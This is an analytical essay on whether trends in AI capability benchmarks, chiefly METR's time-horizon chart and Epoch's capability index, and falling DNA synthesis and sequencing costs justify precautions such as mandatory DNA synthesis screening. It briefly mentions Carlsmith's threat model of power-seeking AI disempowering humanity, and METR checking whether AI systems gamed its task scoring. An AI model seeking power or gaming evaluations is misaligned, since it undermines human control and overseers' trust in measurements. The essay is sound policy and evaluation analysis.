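# How far trends in AI capability and biotechnology justify precautions against speculative risks

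## The argument from a trend to a precaution

People who call for safeguards on a new technology often argue from a trend rather than from a past disaster. They say that AI systems solve harder problems every year, or that a laboratory technique keeps getting cheaper, and that if this continues, somebody will eventually be able to do great damage. People in environmental policy and philosophy have long disputed whether such reasoning justifies costly action. Much of that dispute concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on unproven harms. The same dispute now arises in policy on artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and in June 2026 a single proposal to the United States Congress covered both fields.

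The proposal concerned DNA synthesis, which means building a physical DNA molecule with the sequence of chemical letters, or bases, that a customer specifies. Companies take orders online and ship the product, and benchtop machines let customers make DNA in their own laboratories. DNA sequencing is the reverse process, which determines the order of the bases in a physical sample and records it as text. Doctors use it to find the genetic causes of disease, and health agencies use it to follow outbreaks.

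The proposal was an open letter, published late on 3 June according to *Open Letter* (2026), a reprint in the biotechnology publication GEN. Two think tanks organised it, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), and FAI hosts the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI; executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which sell synthetic DNA and would have to screen orders; and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The signatories asked Congress to make every seller check its orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate, and keep records. A Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced a similar bill in February (Quiroz-Gutierrez,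 *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026).

Worry about synthesis is older than modern AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that private firms took the first steps against misuse after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that synthesis companies formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009. The new element in the letter is AI, which the signatories write now outperforms PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures. They write that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed, but the trend is hard to dispute". They also describe a "real possibility" that the lack of knowledge which has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands will no longer be much of an obstacle.

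So the signatories concede that the present evidence is unsettled but ask for action anyway, largely because of current trends. Four terms help in judging this argument. A trend is a measured quantity that has moved in one direction over a period, such as the price per DNA base by year. Extrapolation extends a fitted trend beyond the data to estimate future values. A speculative risk is a possible harm of a kind that has not yet occurred, or has not occurred at the feared scale, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. A precaution is a burdensome step taken to prevent or reduce a harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely.

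### Five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Some quantity has been rising or falling.
2. It will continue to do so.
3. At some level of that quantity, a harm becomes feasible.
4. Once the harm is feasible, it is likely enough to matter.
5. Acting before the quantity reaches that level is better than waiting.

The signatories cover all five steps, some very briefly. They write that AI systems "are improving rapidly" (steps 1 and 2), that the knowledge barrier may weaken (step 3), that this barrier has held back bad actors (step 4), and that Congress should act this session (step 5).

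They also write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because governments and scientists accepted the case for it long ago. If the trend argument failed at step 3, the older case would still justify screening, though with somewhat less urgency. That makes screening an easy example. A precaution such as withholding an AI model from the public may have no older case behind it, in which case the five steps alone would have to justify it.

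### What the trend supports

A trend is direct evidence only for step 1, and even that step can fail if the supposed trend is a string of anecdotes. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been "sharply declining for nearly a century". It supports this with a handful of cases. The American and Japanese programmes of the Second World War employed about 4,500 and 3,000 people respectively. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct virus for $100,000. The direction looks clear enough, but the wartime programmes belonged to states, the cult's biological attacks failed, and the Canadians were professionals doing medical research. The cases have no common measure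 that could be plotted as a trend.

Benchmark scores are better evidence. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts tested on a benchmark for troubleshooting virology protocols.

Step 2 needs evidence about what drives the trend and whether those drivers will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts of the evidence up to December 2025, found it plausible that AI progress would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. The past trend is equally consistent with all three outcomes. Choosing among them requires knowing about computing power, energy, data, and how far AI systems can speed up AI research.

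Step 3 requires connecting the measured number to the harmful act, and the evidence for that connection is mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those with AI completed the core work, against 6.6% of those without. There is a similar gap between a design and a working organism. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cautions that biological designs made with AI may not be viable.

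A company can also treat a threshold as crossed without knowing that it has been. According to the CSIS analysts, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected current trends to continue and its models to reach its own high-risk level for biology in the near future. By July it was treating one of its products as having reached that level. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI called this a precautionary approach because it lacked definitive evidence. The forecast came true in the sense that OpenAI applied the safeguards, but it remained unclear whether the product could have helped a novice build a weapon.

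Step 4 is about how many people want to cause mass death, how many of them would try, and how many would overcome the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and regulated materials. Trends in AI scores don't measure motives. The signatories reasonably assume that a lack of knowledge has held bad actors back, but there would have been about as few attacks if few people wanted such weapons.

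Step 5 requires weighing the drawbacks of acting against the dangers of delay. Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies and signed the letter, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that opponents also say deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and compliance costs could burden small companies. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

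### Doubling times

Much of the argument's force comes from exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the quantity is N today and its doubling time is d, then after a time t it is N × 2^(t/d). Researchers often describe AI progress this way. One measure they use is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

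Take a quantity that stands at 1 and doubles every six months. After one year it is 4, after two years 16, and after five years 1,024. Suppose that a harm becomes feasible at 1,000. A year before the quantity gets there, it is still only at about 250, and an observer could easily conclude that three quarters of the distance remains. Any precaution with a lead time of a year (the time between deciding on it and its taking effect) has to begin at that point or earlier. Such delays are ordinary. The US government's screening policy of November 2026, which binds only recipients of federal life-sciences money, comes into full force in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

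The projected date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the threshold. If the true threshold were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the date would move by only about twenty months, so a defender of the argument doesn't need to specify the threshold precisely. But if the doubling time were twelve months instead of six, reaching the original threshold would take ten years instead of five. Both calculations assume that the harm becomes feasible at some level on this particular scale, and the exponential curve is no evidence for that.

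### Harms with and without a record

Speculative risks differ in how much of a record they have, and this affects which step is weakest.

Biological terrorism has happened on a small scale. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which biological agents account for 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in history. This record gives a rough frequency for small attacks but is a poor guide to large ones. The figure is also less reassuring than it looks because it comes mostly from years in which few people had the relevant knowledge, and the signatories expect that to change.

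Nobody has caused a pandemic by ordering synthetic DNA, building a virus from it and releasing it. Yet scientists know the steps in outline, since they have made viruses from synthetic DNA for legitimate research. Investigators can therefore test the steps one at a time on harmless stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did, to find out which are still obstacles.

For some feared harms, even the route is unknown. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers whether AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend could permanently disempower humanity. He lists some possible means, including hacking, but only as illustrations, and he expects any real case to involve mechanisms that people are now badly placed to anticipate. Step 3 is therefore difficult even before anyone measures anything, because nobody can name the test or the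 score at which the danger would begin. The harm may be real, but without a known threshold it is hard to tell how close the trend is to reaching it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose step 1 is certain and each of the other four steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it. The probability that the whole argument holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. So someone who finds every step quite convincing should still think the argument is more likely than not to fail somewhere.

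Carlsmith reasons this way about AI, starting with a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically. Given that, Carlsmith estimates an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. Given both, Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that systems that stay safe in use will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy. The product of these three estimates is about 21%, and the argument has further premises.

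Carlsmith also warns against trusting such products too far. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the steps as more independent than they are. The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. If someone splits each of the four 80% steps in two and gives every piece 80% again out of habit, the total drops from 41% to 17%, although nothing about the world has changed. Using only one or two premises has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to go wrong together. The harm might also arrive by a path that bypasses one of the steps, so Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound on the risk.

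A low probability that all five steps hold can still justify a precaution if the potential loss is large enough. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would cut the expected loss by $5 billion if all five steps hold. At a probability of 41%, its expected benefit is about $2 billion. At 5%, the benefit is still $250 million, so the precaution is worth buying, just as it can be worth insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen. At 1%, the benefit falls to $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

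The $5 billion therefore needs as much scrutiny as the percentages. An advocate who can assume a loss of any size can make the calculation favour any precaution, however weak the steps in the argument for it.

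## Checking what an AI capability trend measures

Step 1 of the argument, that some quantity has been rising, takes some care to check for AI because nobody can measure capability directly. People who describe AI progress as exponential usually have in mind the time horizon chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR builds the chart

METR begins with a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as answering a question about programming language syntax. One of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours, is repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

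METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, working from roughly the same instructions as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't raise much. If nobody tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

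METR then runs each AI system on the same tasks several times and records passes and failures. Staff check suspicious passes to see whether the system gamed the scoring. A typical system passes nearly all the short tasks and fails more often as the tasks get longer.

To turn this record into a single number, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

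Here t is how long a task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance that the system passes it. METR chooses the h and β that best match each system's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A system with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would pass about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be only about 70 minutes.

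Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. The horizon axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height. The leading systems fall close to a straight line, which means their horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI systems usually finish much sooner. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of roughly that length, it passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

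### Three versions of the trend

METR first published this trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best systems, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading systems' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of those 31. The revision raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because the estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, the trend got steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

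The latest version of METR's time horizon plot appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgment.

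These doubling times (seven months, then a little over four, then 3.6) are not a sound basis for concluding that progress is speeding up or slowing down. The seven months covers all models since 2019, the figure of just over four months (131 days) covers only models since 2023, and METR changed the tasks between versions. Time Horizon 1.1 had also already given a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is faster than the November figure, so comparing only those two would suggest that progress had slowed down.

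### When the tasks run out

All benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading systems have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so results could hardly improve further, and companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

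Once systems score near the maximum on MMLU, their results level off, which looks like a plateau in capability. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time. That length is hard to estimate if the system rarely fails METR's tasks, so the time horizon becomes very uncertain rather than levelling off.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from roughly 5 to 66. METR had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the top half of that interval lay beyond anything it had tested. When the estimate stood at about 14 and a half hours, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like eight or 20.

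In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the result depended on its choice among reasonable statistical methods. The fall from 14 and a half hours to 12 came largely from correcting a mistake in METR's curve-fitting. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about seven hours, and fitting other kinds of curve lowered it by up to 35%. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had strictly improved. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

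So Opus 4.6 was very probably better than the systems before it, but the chart didn't reliably show how much better. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Reliable measurements in that range would require harder tasks, which are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and an experienced programmer would have to agree to spend a month on it.

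### Slopes and levels

The trend can be more reliable than the estimate for any single system, because many errors in those estimates don't change the trend's slope. Suppose that METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should have been. Every task would look twice as long as it is, and every system's horizon would be double its true value. On a logarithmic axis, the whole line would shift up by one doubling and keep the same slope.

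*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It accounts for uncertainty in METR's human timings, many of which rest on a few attempts and some of which are only estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 means that a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours, but this is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the November rate.

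This protection works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might make the error differ, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. METR's March note also points out that the tasks that look longest in noisy data are often the ones whose length somebody has overestimated, so horizons near the top of the range are probably too high.

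Such an error would distort a short, recent trend far more than a long one. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Opus 4.6 one of about 12 hours, a 180-fold increase, or roughly 7.5 doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were six hours, there would have been 6.5 doublings in the same time, and the doubling time would be about 15% longer. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, to Opus 4.6, there were only about 3.6 doublings, so losing one would make the doubling time nearly 40% longer. Among the measure's limitations, METR (2026) lists a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because people never completed most of the longer tasks under timed conditions.

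For precautions, it matters whether a decision depends on the trend's slope or its level. When to begin work on a safeguard depends largely on how fast the technology is advancing, and the long-run slope is fairly good evidence of that. A law covering any model with a horizon above 40 hours would depend on the level, and two competent testers could measure the same model and disagree about whether the law applied to it.

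### Objections to the tasks and the timings

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI systems will soon replace workers or become dangerous.

One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin takes much of the evidence from METR itself, which had listed how its tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little changes while the system is working. METR also scored tasks for "messiness", or how far they shared the awkward features of real work. On the messier half, no system in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

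METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI systems do worse on messy tasks. To address the narrow range of subjects, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were again roughly exponential but at very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This is decent evidence that fast growth isn't limited to programming, although the data were often poorer. The tasks were still benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the growth carries over to real jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds far shorter horizons in data from inside OpenAI and Google.

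Witkin also suspects that AI systems had seen some of the answers. Around 34% of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's longer problems have public solutions, which developers may have included in training data. Memorised answers would be a serious problem for the trend as well as the level, because newer systems might have memorised more. METR's later check is fairly reassuring. METR counted about 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 as public, and leaving them out moved most systems' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a 40% drop, but nearly all of that came from a handful of research tasks on which METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Anthropic also said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

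The human sample is small. Witkin counts 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, by people METR found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Such a sample can't support generalisations about programmers at large. METR doesn't quite make that generalisation, since it presents the times as those of a skilled person who is new to the project, but it concedes that they are noisy. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR argues that because the task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range, even quite large errors barely change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports that argument.

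Witkin found that METR paid the contractors by the hour, so a slow worker earned more. METR also offered bonuses, including one for the fastest finish, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. For someone earning $100 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour brings in $100, while losing the bonus for the fastest finish costs $400. The scheme therefore rewarded speed, except in contractors who had given up on winning the bonus and could earn more by working slowly. This may well have inflated the times. It would distort the slope of the trend only if people slowed down proportionally more on long tasks than on short ones, which is possible, since a contractor who is ten hours into a task has more to gain from an unhurried finish.

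On the whole, Witkin is persuasive about the trend's level and about how much the tasks differ from real work. But "almost nothing" is too strong for the trend's slope, which has held up under a change of tasks, a check for public solutions and an outsider's reanalysis.

### Whether equal steps are equal

One objection would remain even if METR had unlimited money and timed hundreds of people on every task. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026, with support from the research group Forethought, that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, a scale on which equal steps in the number stand for equal steps in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks aren't an interval scale, so although someone who scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone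 who scores 4, it wouldn't make sense to call them 50% better.

Lewis compares the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines scores from about 50 benchmarks into one number per system, much as an IQ score combines different mental tests. Epoch assumes that a system's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

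C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Epoch fits all of these together to the scores of around 200 systems and uses the fitted C as its index. The formula has the same form as METR's, with C replacing the logarithm of the time horizon.

Despite that resemblance, the index climbs in a roughly straight line when plotted by date, while the time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. Lewis says the two charts show essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently. This fits a rule of thumb Naam mentions, that each doubling of the 80% time horizon goes with a rise of about five points on the index.

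The table applies that rule to an invented series of AI systems, one a year, each five index points above the last. The final column shows their scores on a single benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and an α of 0.2, calculated with Epoch's formula.

| Year | Capability index | 80% time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 135 | 30 minutes | 73% |
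| 3 | 140 | 1 hour | 88% |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours | 95% |
| 5 | 150 | 4 hours | 98% |

Every column describes the same systems, but the trend depends on the measure. Progress on the index is steady at five points a year. Progress measured in hours accelerates, with yearly gains of 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Progress on the benchmark slows almost to nothing, with yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points.

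The index draws on many tests, but it may not be the right measure because its equal steps depend on the curve that Epoch assumed. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well and space the systems differently. Researchers also write new benchmarks to separate the current leaders, and if the newer tests pick up finer differences, scores can climb faster even if the systems aren't improving faster.

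Hours seem a better unit still because they have a true zero and a plain meaning, but Lewis points out that if they were equal steps of capability, a single version update would count as a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so the update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined. Hours are easier to defend as a measure of economic value, because employers pay for labour by the hour, but that defence still needs evidence that the tasks on the chart resemble tasks that employers pay for.

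METR's own data contain evidence of uneven steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

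Measured by difficulty instead of time, recent AI progress would look even faster compared with earlier progress, so this correction doesn't necessarily support doubts that AI is speeding up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that increase was in the easy range. Opus 4.6 then raised the horizon from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a much harder range, in 14 months.

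### Claims that survive rescaling

Lewis's objection doesn't apply to a claim that stays true however the axis is stretched, as long as higher scores stay higher. Rankings meet this condition, so the table does show that the year 4 system is better than the year 3 system in every column. Claims that a system has passed a particular point, such as the average expert's score, also meet it, as do comparisons of how long it took to cover the same range of scores. If one company took twelve months to get from 140 to 145 on the index and another took six, the second was faster, however much improvement those five points represent.

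Progress in AI capability can't be called "accelerating" on this basis, because that compares the pace on two stretches of the scale whose steps may differ in size. "Twice as capable" and "the biggest leap yet" are unsupported for the same reason. The hours on METR's chart do grow exponentially, but that doesn't show that capability in general does.

Claims of acceleration are nevertheless common, and some have serious evidence behind them. Epoch AI found that several measures, including its own index, began rising faster in 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis suggests that these measures may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration. New benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best, multiplied at about the same time.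 METR's collection has a similar change in content, from very short tasks to longer ones that may distinguish more sharply between systems. Epoch also cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check than mathematics and programming.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Uneven steps in the index could account for this only if a recent point represented about half as much capability as an earlier one. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the evidence, so it is hard to assess.

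Lewis's objection shows that nobody can infer from these charts alone that AI progress is accelerating. It doesn't show that progress is steady. It also weakens the argument for precautions less than it might seem to, because that argument needs a threshold and a rough date for reaching it, and neither requires a scale with equal steps. If the threshold were the ability of the table's year 5 system, AI would reach it in year 5 in every column. But an advocate who says that AI is twice as dangerous as last year because the time horizon has doubled does need such a scale, and doesn't have one.

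### A checklist for capability charts

The same questions apply to any chart of AI capability that somebody offers as a reason for a precaution:

1. **What did people count?** Find the actual tasks and how somebody scored them. "Capability" on the axis is usually a label for something narrower.
2. **Where does the yardstick come from?** If the scale rests on human performance, look for how many people took part, how skilled they were, and how much is estimate.
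3. **How close is the best system to the hardest task?** Near the top, an ordinary benchmark flattens and a time horizon becomes very uncertain. Both can mislead about the pace of progress.
4. **Did the tasks or the method change along the way?** If so, compare old and new systems only where somebody has run both on the same version.
5. **Does the claim concern a level, a slope or a change of slope?** A slope over many doublings can survive errors that ruin a level. A recent bend in the line is much easier to produce by accident.
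6. **Would the claim survive a different axis?** Redraw a logarithmic chart with ordinary spacing, or the other way round. If the conclusion disappears, it came from the choice of scale.
7. **Can outsiders check the data?** ErnestScribbler could rework METR's chart because METR publishes its data, while the evidence behind the Anthropic figure is mostly out of reach.

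## Checking what a biotechnology cost trend measures

Biotechnology trends avoid one problem with AI capability charts, because dollars and DNA bases are proper units. A price that drops from 20 cents to 10 has halved, whatever scale the chart uses. But "the falling cost of genetic engineering" could refer to the cost of reading DNA, making short strands of it, or making whole genes, or to how much DNA one person can handle in a day. These have changed at very different speeds.

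Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst in Seattle, has collected figures on the costs of DNA synthesis and sequencing since 2000. Hardly anybody published such figures at first, and Carlson (2022), in *DNA synthesis cost data*, recalls telephoning people for rough estimates and searching journal articles for the performance of machines. The Economist made his charts famous in 2006 as "Carlson curves", a name he was slow to accept because they are "just data rather than a law of the universe". For his latest update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, he still relied on price surveys and interviews with people in the industry.

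### Reading DNA

For sequencing, Carlson recommends figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, project management and most of the analysis of the results. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* lists the cost of sequencing a human genome on this measure as about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in May 2022, when the series ends, a 190,000-fold fall. If the cost had only kept pace with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, it would have been about $74,000 in May 2022.

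The cost fell unevenly. Until 2007 the centres used an older method, and costs roughly followed Moore's law. In January 2008 they moved to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once, and the cost fell sharply. A genome cost about $3 million that month. By about 2016, Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* was plotting a manufacturer's price of $1,000, which implies a halving roughly every eight months. The next halving, to NHGRI's $500, took about six years. A manufacturer's price differs somewhat from an institute's costs, but that difference is much too small to explain the slowdown. Extending the eight-month trend from 2016 would have given a cost of about $2 per genome by 2022.

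Prices have kept falling since, though more slowly than in 2008. Jay Therrien of the manufacturer Ultima Genomics told The Scientist, in *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*, that its price per genome had fallen from $100 to $80 in a little over two years. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have fallen to about $50. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October.

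The product being priced also changed in 2008, with the switch to newer machines. The older machines read 500 to 600 bases at a time, and NHGRI assumes that they had to cover the genome six times for a good result. Most of the newer ones read 75 to 150 bases at a time and need to cover it 30 times. A genome therefore takes five times as many bases, so with the switch the price per base fell by a factor five times larger than the price per genome did. For the later figures, NHGRI also assumes that a laboratory can line up its fragments against an existing human genome, but there is no such reference for an organism that nobody has sequenced.

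In 2026, the price of sequencing a genome depends on who is buying and what they want. Ultima's $60 price applies to a machine that can process 60,000 genomes a year. PacBio (2026) lists a genome at $345 on machines that read much longer stretches of DNA. Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599. Adding Ultima's $60 to the end of NHGRI's series would make the recent fall look steeper than it was, because the $60 is a manufacturer's figure for high-volume use, while NHGRI tracked what laboratories spent.

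The cost of sequencing has fallen most dramatically, but this trend is the least relevant to the open letter's worry about people making dangerous DNA. Sequencing reads DNA rather than making it, though cheaper sequencing does help companies that make genes, since they sequence their products to check them.

### Making short strands

Companies usually build DNA chemically, one base at a time. Errors accumulate as the strand grows, so the practical limit is about 300 bases, according to *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, a guide from the European think tank CFG. Biologists call these short strands oligonucleotides, or oligos, and join them to make genes.

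The traditional method makes each sequence separately in a small column. Carlson gives its price as 15 cents per base in 2003, 8 cents in 2009 and 5 cents in 2017. At that rate the price halves about every nine years, much slower than the trend people have in mind when they talk about exponential biotechnology.

The newer method grows up to a million different sequences side by side on a surface called an array, and they normally come off as a mixed pool. Carlson can give only a range of claimed prices for these, from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base, so the true price could fall a hundredfold and still be within the range. It is also unclear how current the range is, because he gave the same numbers in an earlier post, *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*. There he was quoting two other researchers, who were estimating costs, and he warned that a cost is not a price.

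This uncertainty matters less to someone buying a gene. Even at the top of the range, a thousand bases of array DNA cost about a dollar. A company may need several times that much DNA to assemble a thousand-base gene, but it sells the gene for $70 or more. Most of the price must therefore cover other things, such as assembly, removing errors, checking the result and running the business, so cheaper oligos would barely change it.

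### Making genes

Gene prices fell quickly for a while. In Carlson's table, each base of an assembled gene cost $4 in 2003, $1 in 2006, 39 cents in 2009, 15 cents in 2014 and 2 cents in 2017. The price fell 200-fold in 14 years, halving every 22 months on average, slightly faster than Moore's law.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with sellers' advertised prices. Twist Bioscience's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2018), a draft prospectus for investors, reports that competitors' published prices in November 2017 ranged from 17 cents to $3 per base, while Twist charged 9 cents. These prices were for clonal genes, which the seller copies from a single molecule and checks, so they cost more than unchecked fragments. Large customers may also have paid much less than the list price. Twist had agreed to supply one of them, Ginkgo Bioworks, with up to 1.3 billion bases over four years. But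 a series that switches from one kind of price to another can show a fall that no buyer experienced.

Following one product from one seller avoids this problem, and it shows a flat price. Twist Bioscience charged 9 cents per base for clonal genes of up to 1,800 bases in 2026, the same as in 2018. Its unchecked gene fragments now cost 7 cents per base, as they did in 2020 according to the prospectus section *Synthetic biology products*. GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis & DNA Synthesis Services* lists the same price. The main recent change was at Elegen, which cut its lowest price for clonal DNA to 7 cents in January 2026. Published gene prices have therefore been roughly level since at least 2018, although inflation has made a constant 9 cents somewhat cheaper in real terms.

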